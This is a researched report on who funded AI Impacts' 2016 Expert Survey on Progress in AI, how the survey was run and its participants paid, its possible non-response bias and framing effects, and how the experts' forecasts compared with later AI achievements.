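# How AI Impacts Funded Its 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI

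## Who backed AI Impacts and its co-authors, 2014 to 2017

AI Impacts, a small research project on the future of AI, ran the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI with academics at Oxford and Yale. They asked machine learning researchers when AI would overtake people at particular tasks, at whole jobs and at everything. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team contacted 1,634 researchers with papers at the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML conferences, two of the main machine learning venues, and that 352 of them (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The central questions were about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

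The survey required money for staff time and for the financial reward offered to people for completing it, but nobody involved appears to have published a budget. The public evidence is mostly grant announcements, one sentence of acknowledgement at the end of the paper, and the authors' affiliations. These are enough to work out who could have paid for each expense, but often not enough to establish who actually paid.

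### AI Impacts and its host

AI Impacts says Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded it in 2014. Grace was then a part-time researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the theory of keeping very capable AI safe. Christiano often collaborated with MIRI. They built the first version of the website themselves. According to MIRI's *An improved “AI Impacts” website* (2015), a donor then gave MIRI money specifically to improve the site, and MIRI worked with the founders to move the old pages to a sturdier platform.

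MIRI has also acted as the project's fiscal sponsor, meaning a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project that is not itself a charity. AI Impacts asks donors to make cheques payable to MIRI and to write "For AI Impacts" on the memo line so that MIRI knows where to direct the money. A grant to MIRI may therefore be for AI Impacts, and money that reaches AI Impacts through MIRI is not necessarily a gift from MIRI, since sponsored projects typically raise their own money.

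The case for funding this work was that many decisions depend on AI timelines, meaning estimates of when AI will reach given levels of ability. Grace and Christiano wrote in the site's introductory post, "Seven years to prepare is very different from seventy years to prepare." AI Impacts described public discussion of these questions as fragmented and lacking in credibility. Its intended readers included researchers, policymakers and philanthropists who fund AI research, so some of the people it might ask for money were also people it hoped would use the results.

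When AI Impacts opened its donations page in May 2015, Grace (2015) argued for donating on the grounds that AI is a very big deal, forecasting it is a neglected part of preparing for it, and cheap projects could improve the forecasts. Grace hoped to put numbers on these claims later.

A project that won money in the same grant competition as AI Impacts shows more concretely how a funder might use a forecast. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher, proposed to model which kinds of AI safety work give the most value for money. According to the abstract, on the page for the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, the answer depends on when human-level AI will arrive. Direct work on safety is better value if it is coming soon, while theory and building up the field's capacity are better if it is far off. The model therefore needed a probability distribution over timelines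 as one of its inputs.

### The 2015 grant programme and the $49,310 award

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a Boston-based nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In January 2015 it published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Elon Musk cited this agreement among researchers when he pledged $10 million for such research.

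The Future of Life Institute (FLI) used the pledge to run a grant competition. Its call for proposals offered about $6 million in the first round, for projects of up to three years starting on 1 September 2015, and promised confidential expert review of the kind that US government science funders use. Nearly 300 applicants responded. FLI announced in *$11M AI safety research program launched* that it had picked 37 teams and planned to give them about $7 million. The money came from Musk and from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker funded mainly by the foundation Good Ventures and since renamed Coefficient Giving. FLI's *2016 Annual Report* puts the total at $7.1 million, while its current programme page lists $6.5 million.

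Open Philanthropy probably contributed about $1 million, because FLI planned to spend $11 million in total ($7 million immediately and $4 million later) and Musk had pledged $10 million. FLI didn't divide its list of awards by donor, so it is unclear whose money went to AI Impacts.

FLI awarded $49,310 for AI Impacts, with Grace as the lead researcher. The grant was small for the competition, in which FLI had advertised project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000. The money went to MIRI, whose *Grants and fundraisers* (2015) announced a total of $299,310 from FLI, of which $250,000 was for MIRI's own research over three years and the rest was for AI Impacts.

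In July 2015, Grace (2015) reported two grants in a short post, *New funding for AI Impacts*. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had given $8,700 for work until September 2015, and the FLI money would cover another year. The two grants totalled $58,010. Grace expected them to pay one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and website upkeep. For comparison, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each. Grace told readers that, with the new funding, AI Impacts no longer urgently needed support, and that further donations would probably go to extras such as contract work and data collection.

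FLI probably did not know that it was paying for a survey when it made the award. The project summary, which FLI later reprinted above the interview in *AI Researcher Katja Grace* (Kumar, 2016), describes two lines of work. One was an estimate of the brain's computing power, to judge when computers would have enough hardware to match it. Grace had already made a preliminary estimate in "traversed edges per second", a benchmark for supercomputers. The other was a collection of cases in which a technology had improved abruptly, as evidence on whether AI might do the same. The plan for the coming year was to continue both, publish articles on several projects already under way, and "start several new projects", a phrase broad enough to cover a survey or almost anything else.

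On 30 March 2016 Grace wrote on the AI Impacts blog, "We're making a survey", and asked readers to suggest concrete AI tasks for it. That post and all the fieldwork fell within the year the FLI grant was meant to cover. If the money lasted as planned, FLI was paying for the project's part-time researcher while the team wrote the questions and sent them out. Of the published sums, the FLI grant is the most likely to have supported the fieldwork, but this is inferred from the timing and not from any statement by FLI or AI Impacts.

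FLI was happy to be associated with the result. Kumar's piece, part of a series on FLI's grantees, cites the survey of 352 researchers but misdates it to 2015. FLI's list of its grantees' 2016 publications includes nothing by Grace, but that means little because the paper did not appear until May 2017.

### Five authors and their employers

According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Grace and John Salvatier ran the survey for AI Impacts in collaboration with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. The 2017 paper lists Grace under FHI and AI Impacts, Salvatier under AI Impacts, Dafoe under FHI and Yale's political science department, Zhang under Yale, and Evans under FHI. It doesn't list MIRI as an affiliation, even though MIRI held AI Impacts' money.

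These affiliations don't necessarily show who paid each author. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* describes Grace and Dafoe as "research associates", a title that people could hold while working elsewhere. Jan Leike, another associate, kept it after moving to DeepMind. Dafoe was an assistant professor at Yale, so Yale presumably paid most of Dafoe's salary. Evans is the clearest case of an author on FHI's staff. The review lists Evans's post as a research fellowship of the Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning, which suggests that Alexander Tamas, a private donor, funded at least some of the salary. FLI also thanked Tamas as a donor in its 2016 report.

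It is less clear who paid Salvatier. The grants that Grace announced in 2015 were enough for one part-time researcher, but two people from AI Impacts ran the survey. Salvatier also wrote two machine learning papers with Evans in 2016, so some of the pay may have come from Oxford. It may instead have come from other donors. AI Impacts lists the Center for Effective Altruism and a company called Fathom Computing among its past supporters, but gives no dates or amounts.

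Besides its researchers' time, Yale appears to have provided the survey's ethics review. The consent page in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* refers participants with questions about their rights to the Yale University Human Subjects Committee. The authors do not thank Yale as a funder.

FLI also funded work at Oxford, in far larger amounts than it gave AI Impacts. It recommended $1.5 million for a strategic AI research centre under Bostrom, run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge, to study AI policy. It also awarded Evans $227,212 for a separate project with a MIRI researcher on algorithms that infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Existing algorithms assumed that people act optimally, and Evans wanted ones that would allow for procrastination, impulsiveness and miscalculation.

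Evans's award is a poor match for a survey of AI researchers because its stated purpose has nothing to do with forecasting, though it may have paid for some of Evans's working hours. The centre is a better match in theme, and FHI reported the survey under "AI strategy", the same heading it used to report hiring a policy researcher for the centre. But FHI did not describe the survey as the centre's work. Bostrom's documented connection to the survey is intellectual. Grace and colleagues thank Bostrom for inspiring the work, and they adapted their definition of HLMI from an earlier survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller.

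FHI clearly regarded the survey as partly its own. It reported the completed survey in its annual review and lists Grace and colleagues' paper among its publications.

### What the three thanked funders could have paid for

Grace and colleagues thank FHI, FLI and Open Philanthropy "for supporting this work" but give no amounts. "Supporting" could mean funding the survey, paying a salary or making a grant to AI Impacts as a whole.

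FHI's $8,700 probably didn't pay for the fieldwork. It was for work up to September 2015, half a year before Grace's blog post about making a survey, so it could have paid for early thinking at most. The thanks to FHI are more likely for Evans's time and the institute's general backing, or for a later payment that neither side announced.

FLI's $49,310 covers the right months, but it was a small sum to stretch over a researcher's year and the participants' payments as well.

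Open Philanthropy made a $32,000 grant directly to AI Impacts, but Good Ventures' *AI Impacts* dates the award to December 2016, more than five months after the last participant had answered the survey. The grant was for general support, meaning it funded the organisation's work as a whole rather than one project. Open Philanthropy gave its purpose as work on "strategic questions related to potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The grant cannot have paid the survey's bills as they came in, but because it was unrestricted, AI Impacts could in principle have used it to make up for earlier spending.

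In December 2016 the team had not yet finished checking for non-response bias, which arises when people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who do not. In February 2017 it collected citation counts and years of seniority for people who had answered and for a sample of those who had not. Connor Flexman, a contributor to AI Impacts, gathered the demographic data. The paper came out in May 2017. Grace had estimated in 2015 that the FLI money would run out in September 2016, so the $32,000 may well have paid for this last stage of the project.

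The authors may also have had Open Philanthropy's earlier contribution in mind. Open Philanthropy had provided some of the money in FLI's programme, so it was already indirectly backing AI Impacts when the survey went out.

MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists tax filings for every year from 2014 to 2017, with accountants' reviews for the first two years and audits for the last two, but gives no separate figure for AI Impacts. Estimates of AI safety spending from the time put the project's spending at about $20,000 a year in 2016 and 2017. That figure is the FLI award spread over two years, so it is not independent evidence of what AI Impacts spent. It also leaves out the Open Philanthropy grant.

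The three announced grants to AI Impacts from mid-2015 to the end of 2016 add up to $90,010. This total excludes any private donations, and an unknown part of it went to work other than the survey. The table below lists these grants alongside FLI's two Oxford awards.

| Funder | Sum | Date | Stated purpose | Documented link to the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FHI | $8,700 | Announced July 2015, for work to September 2015 | AI Impacts' work | Authors thank FHI; grant period ended before the fieldwork |
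| FLI, with money from Musk and Open Philanthropy | $49,310 | September 2015 to September 2016 | AI Impacts: brain computing power, jumps in technology, new projects | Authors thank FLI; grant period covers the fieldwork |
| FLI | $1,500,000 | 2015 | Strategic AI research centre under Bostrom | None specific to this award |
| FLI | $227,212 | 2015 | Evans's work on learning human preferences | None, apart from Evans being a co-author |
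| Open Philanthropy | $32,000 | December 2016 | General support for AI Impacts | Authors thank Open Philanthropy; award came after the fieldwork and before the paper |

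## Running the survey and paying its participants in 2016

### Writing and testing the questions

The team interviewed machine learning researchers to develop its questions, but Grace and colleagues do not report how many researchers it interviewed or whether it paid them. In a blog post, Grace (2016) asked readers to suggest tasks that AI couldn't yet do but might manage before it surpassed people at everything. Grace wanted tasks from many subfields, ranging from nearly solved to very hard. The post gave 13 examples, and several, such as assembling any LEGO set from its instructions, appeared with small changes in the final list of 32 tasks.

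Readers replied with dozens more. Some of the final tasks closely resemble their suggestions, including writing a bestselling novel, reading a passage aloud as convincingly as a voice actor, and working out the physical laws of a world by observing it. The team may have thought of these independently, but the blog was a free source of ideas.

Grace (2017) mentions in passing in *Some survey results!* that the team also tested questions on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. These tests compared two ways of asking for the same forecast. One version asked in how many years there would be a 50% chance of HLMI, and the other asked how likely HLMI was within 20 years. A consistent forecaster's answers to the two would agree, but the Mechanical Turk workers mostly gave later forecasts in the second version, as the AI researchers later did. Nobody knew which version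 was more accurate, so the team gave each one to half of the participants and averaged the results.

AI Impacts acknowledges a typo that testing missed. The second version of the HLMI question referred to the next 40 years, while the other questions referred to the next 50.

### Inviting 1,634 researchers

The team invited the authors by email and collected answers for eight weeks. The email did not mention the survey's content or goals because Grace and colleagues were concerned that people with strong views would be the most likely to take part. The team also promised confidentiality and kept the survey short. Each participant answered only a random selection of the questions, and the estimated median completion time was 12 minutes.

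The topic was obvious to anyone who clicked the link. The consent page, which AI Impacts has published with the rest of the questionnaire, was titled "2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI", and the first questions were about HLMI or the automation of jobs. People who disliked the subject could still leave at that point.

The team also told participants on the consent page that the study had no known risks and that they could stop at any time. The page listed Yale's ethics committee as a contact, but Grace and colleagues do not mention an approval in their paper. By contrast, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the team's 2023 survey, names the University of Bonn's ethics committee and gives a reference number.

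The response rate of 21% (352 people) is fairly typical for a survey of experts. The 2024 paper cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, and a survey of life scientists with a rate of 15.7%. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports a 17% response rate among authors from the same two conferences six years later.

The team's counts of the 2016 participants differ. Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, refers to 355 researchers, while the paper compares the demographics of 406 "respondents" with those of people who did not respond. The paper does not explain the gap between 352 and 406. The larger number may include people who started the survey but answered too little of it for their responses to be used. It may also include people from "an initial round", in which AI Impacts notes that a few participants may have seen a slightly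 different version of one question.

### A one-in-ten chance of $250

Grace and colleagues mention the payment only once in the paper, writing that they offered participants "a financial reward for completing the survey". On the closing screen of the questionnaire that AI Impacts published, the team told participants that it was sending "every 10th person $250 as an expression of gratitude".

A one-in-ten chance of $250 is worth $25 on average. For a 12-minute survey, that is equivalent to $125 an hour.

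If the team paid every tenth person out of 352, it made 35 payments and spent $8,750. If it counted all 406 people in the demographic comparison, it made 40 payments and spent $10,000. Either sum is roughly a fifth of FLI's $49,310 award to AI Impacts. These are estimates from the stated terms, since the team has not published a record of what it paid. The true figure could be lower if some respondents never reached the closing screen or some winners declined the money.

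The terms may also have changed while the survey was running. The published questionnaire's file name, "16-05-17 AI Survey 12 – final", appears to include the date 17 May 2016, two weeks after the first responses came in. People who answered before then may have had a different offer, or none.

It is unclear where the money came from. In 2015, Grace planned to spend nearly all of the FHI and FLI grants on a part-time researcher, which would have left little room for a bill of about $9,000. AI Impacts may have spent less on salary than Grace expected or used private donations, or one of the universities may have paid. No public evidence shows which of these happened.

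### Costs with no public figure

The participants' payments were probably not the largest expense, but nobody has published how many hours the five researchers spent on the survey. Unlike the paper, the survey's closing screen lists both Grace and Salvatier under MIRI. MIRI may therefore have paid Salvatier, whose funding is otherwise unclear, but an affiliation is weak evidence of a salary.

The Mechanical Turk tests cost money, though such workers are usually paid little. The team also needed survey software, and used Qualtrics, a commercial service that many universities already license. Somebody also had to find email addresses for more than 1,600 people and send out the prizes.

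Connor Flexman researched the demographics of 805 people (the 406 respondents and 399 others) using academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar. At five minutes per person, which is only a guess, this would have taken about 67 hours. The authors thank Flexman for the work but don't say whether it was paid.

### What the payment may have done to the sample

Paying participants can reduce non-response bias. A researcher who already cares about the future of AI may fill out a survey about it for free, while one who finds the subject dull needs another reason. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods, which Grace wrote in 2025, the payments are meant to raise the response rate across the board, so that the results depend less on who is interested. But money can also skew a sample towards people for whom the sum matters more. An expected $25 is probably more attractive to a PhD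 student than to a senior researcher at a large technology company.

Survey experiments have generally found that paying everyone raises response rates more than a prize draw does, and that sending money with the invitation works better than promising it for later. The 2016 offer was weak by these standards, because payment was uncertain and came afterwards. However, the odds were much better than in a typical prize draw, where hundreds of people compete for one gift card.

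A draw also saves a lot of administration. The respondents came from 43 countries, and sending 35 payments is much easier than sending 352. Grace later called sending guaranteed payments to people in many countries a "miserable downside" of paying participants. The team hasn't said why it chose a draw in 2016, but convenience would be a good enough reason.

The best evidence that paying AI researchers makes them more likely to respond comes from a later trial. In 2023, Grace and colleagues offered $50 to one group of about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another group of the same size. The response rate was substantially higher in the paid group, and the team then offered the money to everyone. The $50 was guaranteed and was twice the expected value of the one-in-ten chance of $250 offered in 2016, so the trial is weak evidence of how well the 2016 offer worked. The 2016 paper reports no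 unpaid comparison group.

It is also unclear what people knew about the reward when they decided whether to take part. The team has not published the wording of the invitation, which mattered more than the closing screen because participants saw that screen only after they had finished. An email that promised "a one in ten chance of $250" might have had a different effect from one that mentioned only a reward.

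### Who answered and who did not

To check for non-response bias, Grace and colleagues compared the respondents with a random sample of 399 people who had not responded.

| Measure | Respondents | Non-respondents | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean citations | 2,740 | 4,528 | 0.011 |
| Mean years since starting a PhD | 8.6 | 11.1 | 0.00006 |
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% | 0.020 |
| Undergraduate study in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% | 0.28 |
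| Undergraduate study in North America | 25.4% | 22.1% | 0.31 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the two groups were alike. By the usual threshold of 0.05, respondents had significantly fewer citations and less experience, and significantly fewer of them were women. The paper describes the differences as "small", which understates the gap in citations, since the respondents' average was about 40% lower. A few very well-known researchers can distort an average, but the gap is about as large when the team compares the logarithms of the citation counts, which reduces their influence.

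This pattern could have arisen because the payment appealed most to junior researchers, or because senior researchers were busier or got more email. Without an unpaid group, the data can't separate these explanations.

A difference between the groups biases the forecasts only if it is linked to a difference in opinion. The team tested for such links among the respondents with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how forecasts vary with each trait while holding the others constant. The team found no significant relationship between respondents' HLMI forecasts and their citations, seniority or gender.

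The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the missing senior researchers could have affected the results. They imply that non-respondents were more senior by about 0.29 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people vary). In the regression, each standard deviation of seniority goes with a forecast about 10% further into the future, so non-respondents' seniority would put their forecasts about 3% further out. They also had more citations, which would pull their forecasts about 2% the other way, so the two effects nearly cancel out. The regression is imprecise, but even if the true effect of seniority were two standard errors larger than the estimate, the shift would be only about 11%, or five years on a 45-year forecast. This assumes that seniority is related to opinions in the same way among non-respondents as among respondents.

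The regression is less reassuring about gender, because only about 22 of the 406 respondents were women, too few to estimate well whether their forecasts differed from men's. But women were also a small minority of the non-respondents, so their absence could not have changed the overall results much.

Where people had studied as undergraduates strongly predicted their forecasts, but the two groups were similar in this respect. Grace and colleagues can therefore reasonably rule out a large bias from the traits they measured.

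The survey team did not measure non-respondents' opinions, and they acknowledge that traits they didn't measure could still have biased the results. Two researchers with the same seniority, citations and background may differ completely in how much they worry about AI, which could affect whether they finish a survey about it. Even among respondents, 33% had given little or very little thought to when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, while 39% had thought about it a lot or a great deal. There are no such figures for non-respondents.

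In 2025, AI Impacts suggested learning more about people who don't take part by offering some people much more money than others. If the larger payment brought in many more people and their answers were much the same, reluctance to take part would probably have little to do with opinions about AI. If the answers changed, the size of the change would help to estimate the bias. The team could not make this comparison in 2016 because, under the terms shown on the closing screen, everyone had the same chance of the same prize.

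## What the survey found, how it was used and how its forecasts fared

The respondents' combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years of 2016, or by 2061, and a 10% chance within nine years. Each person supplied three points, such as the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%.

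Respondents' answers varied widely, so 45 years was not a typical one. Some people were almost certain that HLMI would arrive within about 15 years, while others saw almost no chance of it within a century. Few seemed to know how much they disagreed. Grace pointed out in 2017 that more than half guessed their own view differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's.

Forecasts differed most by where respondents had studied as undergraduates. The combined forecast was 30 years for those who had studied in Asia and 74 years for those in North America. The gap remains in the team's regression, where a North American undergraduate degree is associated with a forecast nearly three times as far away as an Asian one. Grace and colleagues do not explain the difference.

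Respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity. The median answers were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". These add up to only 80% because each median was calculated separately. Grace thought a 5% chance of something near extinction deserved special notice from any group of scientists, but added that people might be misusing small probabilities.

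The team also showed respondents an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that a very capable system with slightly wrong goals could do great harm. About 70% thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought working on that problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

### How the wording changed the answers

Some participants answered a different question about the same future. They forecast when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any job, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was 122 years.

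The forecast for full automation is inconsistent with the one for HLMI. Jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every job, and full automation can't come later than HLMI. Yet the respondents put it 77 years later. For a 20-year horizon, their median forecasts were a 10% chance of HLMI and a 0.01% chance of full automation.

Grace offered some possible explanations in a podcast interview, *How well can we actually predict the future?* (Wiblin and Harris 2018). The people asked about full automation had first given dates for four specific jobs and named one they expected to be automated very late, so they had been thinking concretely about what work involves. People asked about "tasks" may have pictured things that take five minutes. Others may have taken human-level ability to mean the ability of someone with no particular skills. An AI researcher the team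 interviewed beforehand had suggested adding the occupations question because he expected a very different answer.

The forecasts also depended on whether people were asked for a year or a probability. People asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median answer of 40 years away, while people asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. If the two groups had held the same view and expressed it consistently, the second median would have been 50%. This comparison is possible only because of the typo in the second version.

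Grace guessed, without much confidence, that people like to give low probabilities whenever they can. If asked how likely something is by a given year, they would choose a low number. If asked for the year when it reaches a high probability, they would have to name one, so they would choose a distant date, even if they would have called the event unlikely by then when asked directly. In the regression, asking for years shortened the HLMI forecasts by about 29%.

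The forecasts for individual jobs, in years from 2016 to a 50% chance of full automation, were as follows.

| Job | Studied in Europe | Studied in North America | Studied in Asia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truck driver | 13.2 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Retail salesperson | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.0 |
| Surgeon | 46.4 | 41.0 | 31.4 |
| AI researcher | 80.0 | 123.6 | 109.0 |

These figures come from the 2018 journal version. In the first preprint, Grace and colleagues mislabeled the first three rows, so surgeons appear to lose their jobs decades before truck drivers.

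The AI researchers predicted that their own job would be automated last. The writer Scott Alexander, who disclosed a personal relationship with Grace, suggested on the blog Slate Star Codex in 2017 that this might not be vanity, since they know in detail how hard AI research is but may have only a vague idea of what a novelist does. Alexander also concluded from the gap between the HLMI and full automation dates that it is hard to claim AI experts have a strong opinion on the timing.

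### Comparison with two other surveys

Earlier surveys had mostly produced earlier dates for HLMI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which 170 of 549 people replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040. The most comparable figure from the 2016 survey is 2057, the median among respondents who, like Müller and Bostrom's, were asked for a year.

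The difference may be partly due to who answered. The largest group in the earlier survey was 72 people from conferences on artificial general intelligence, a branch of the field that aims directly at human-level AI. Their median was 2040, while the median for the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors was 2050. The mix of respondents could therefore explain up to about ten years of the 17-year gap.

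The definition could explain much of the remaining difference. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Grace and colleagues asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace was still surprised that the dates had moved later after several years of rapid progress, but the stricter definition made her less so.

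*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) surveyed 200 authors from two general AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and more than 500 readers of a news article about a poker-playing AI. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI experts, 2065 among the roboticists and 2039 among the readers.

Grace and colleagues cite Walsh's results as evidence that their own would hold outside machine learning. Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, which is easier to meet than the 2016 survey's, though Grace and colleagues call the two questions "almost identical". If the two groups had similar views, Walsh's experts should therefore have given earlier dates than the 2016 respondents, but they gave slightly later ones. They were probably more cautious, although Walsh had to estimate the 2061 median from answer options that jumped from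 2050 to 2075.

Walsh also describes a survey that the AI researcher Oren Etzioni ran in March 2016, two months before the AI Impacts survey began. Etzioni asked fellows of the main American AI association when "superintelligence" would arrive. None of the 80 who replied chose the next ten years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Superintelligence is a much higher standard than HLMI, so these answers don't contradict the AI Impacts results.

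### Attention and influence

The survey got a lot of attention for an academic paper. *New Scientist* reported its date of roughly 2060 soon after the preprint came out, and Elon Musk responded on Twitter that 2030 to 2040 was more likely. *Yet another misguided prediction about AI* (2017), a post on a Utrecht University research group's blog, rejected both dates. Its writer thought it obvious that computers of the current kind would never write good poems or understand mathematics.

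AI Impacts counts at least 20 outlets, popular blogs and industry sites that covered the survey in *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI*. Most summarised the findings, and they often highlighted the gap between Asian and North American forecasts and the 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, which they usually described as low.

Altmetric, a company that tracks online mentions of research, ranked the paper 16th among the most discussed articles of 2017. The mentions behind the ranking included 4,708 tweets, 137 news stories and 24 Facebook posts by 15 November, according to NISO's *Altmetric Reveals Most-mentioned Articles of 2017* (2017). Altmetric can also count citations in policy documents, but those would not show that officials had acted on the survey.

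*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a paper on a later expert survey, also reviews the 2016 survey, alongside Walsh's and Müller and Bostrom's. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), one of the funders thanked in the survey, repeated the forecast in its article about Grace and warned readers that a very similar question had produced a date 75 years later. The article summarizes the evidence fairly, but it doesn't show that FLI changed what it funded.

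The evidence that the survey influenced Open Philanthropy is only slightly stronger. An Open Philanthropy report on AI timelines "leans heavily" on work by Grace and Christiano, so the funder did use AI Impacts' research. But its author last updated the report in July 2016, before the survey results were public, so it must have relied on earlier work. Open Philanthropy made its $32,000 grant in December 2016, the month in which AI Impacts first published its page on the survey. The grant may have been a reward for the survey, but the timing is also consistent with Open Philanthropy already valuing the organisation.

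People quoted the survey's numbers, but none of these examples shows a funder or government deciding differently because of it.

### Whether AI researchers can forecast AI

Earlier research gave reasons to doubt the forecasts before anyone could test them. *How We're Predicting AI*, a 2012 study of past predictions, found that experts' dates were inconsistent with each other and indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Predictors also tended to put AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were writing. Walsh did find a large gap between experts' and the public's predictions, but that doesn't show that the experts were more accurate.

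Grace and colleagues acknowledge similar problems in other fields, citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts on politics predicted events less well than crude statistical extrapolation. They reply that technology may be more predictable than politics. Individual breakthroughs are hard to foresee, but long-run progress in computer hardware, solar energy and some areas of AI has been fairly regular. Averaging many people's forecasts can also cancel out some individual errors.

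Averaging people's answers doesn't remove an error they all share, such as a framing effect. If most people give later dates when asked for a probability, a larger sample will only measure that tendency more precisely. Averaging the answers to the two versions of the question doesn't fix this either, because the correct date may not lie between them.

In 2018 Grace told Wiblin that asking researchers directly when high-level AI would arrive was "probably pretty uninformative" and that their answers were "a small amount of evidence". She still thought the forecasts had some value, because she would expect more researchers to say so if HLMI were very close, and because even poor forecasts gave people a baseline for discussion. She had more hope for methods that combined experts' knowledge with other evidence.

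### How the forecasts fared

The survey's 32 narrower tasks offered a way to test the respondents' forecasts, because the combined forecasts gave 20 of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. The team defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task within a year if it chose to. This makes the forecasts harder to check, because a task can be feasible without anyone having done it.

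The first detailed scoring of the forecasts, Levermore's (2023) *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, was favourable. Levermore judged that AI had achieved ten of the 32 tasks by February 2023, compared with about nine that the experts had expected. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better, and forecasting 50% every time would score 0.25. If the experts had put everything 1.5 times sooner or later, they would have scored about 0.26 or 0.27. After a reader questioned some of the judgements, Levermore regraded two tasks, and the score in the edited post rose to 0.21.

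This is good evidence that the experts got the overall pace about right, but not that they knew which tasks would come first. A forecaster who expected nine successes but had no idea which tasks they would be could have given every task a 28% chance and, with ten successes, scored about 0.22. Levermore's method counted against the experts by rounding their probabilities down, so they may have known somewhat more than this comparison suggests.

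Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), also graded the task forecasts and at first found their accuracy "mind-boggling". The experts had been too early on six tasks and too late on six. But respondents to the 2022 survey gave dates years in the future for tasks that AI had already done, which made Alexander suspect that the earlier group had been lucky. People may give roughly the same number of years for any task that sounds moderately hard, whenever they are asked, and in 2016 that number happened to be about right.

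Grades also depend on which version of the question the grader uses. Levermore and Alexander both used the answers from people who were asked for a number of years, and these were often earlier than the paper's combined forecasts. The table gives both sets of forecasts, along with the median probability from people who were asked about the next ten years.

| Task | Combined forecast for a 50% chance | Median when asked for the year | Median chance by 2026 | Outcome by December 2026 |
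| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2023 | 50% | Achieved |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 25% | Achieved by 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video | 2022 | 2021 | 70% | AlphaStar came close in 2019 but did not use video |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | 2051 | 5% | Achieved in 2025 |
| Prove and generate publishable theorems | 2059 | 2066 | 5% | Proving achieved; generating theorems less clear |

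The translation forecast was close. The task required a system to translate most kinds of text, in most popular languages (including Czech, Chinese and Arabic), as well as someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation. Alexander counted it as unachieved in 2023. Language models now meet that standard, but it is hard to say exactly when they first did.

The accuracy of the experts' forecast for school essays depends on which version of the question is used. The task was to write an essay that would get high grades in a high-school history class and pass plagiarism detectors. Alexander said ChatGPT achieved this in 2023 and called the experts "exactly right". But the paper's combined forecast was about three years too late, and respondents who were asked for a probability gave AI only a one-in-four chance of doing it by 2026.

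StarCraft II is a fast strategy game in which players can't see everything their opponents do. The question required a system to beat the best human players at least half the time "given a video of the screen", a condition that the journal paper's description omits. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals in matches played in December 2018, and in 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of active players. But it received data directly from the game instead of watching the screen, and it was not shown to be better than the very best players. DeepMind might have managed the full task with another year's work, which would make the task "feasible" and the forecast about right, but AlphaStar's results alone can't establish this.

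The experts' combined forecast was about 25 years too late on when AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard annual mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the top human score was 90. The model used a great deal of computation, but the survey question set no limit on that.

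The research task was harder. AI had to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems of this standard, more than 30 years ahead of the combined forecast. But the task also included "generating the theorems to prove", and solving problems that people have already posed doesn't meet that requirement.

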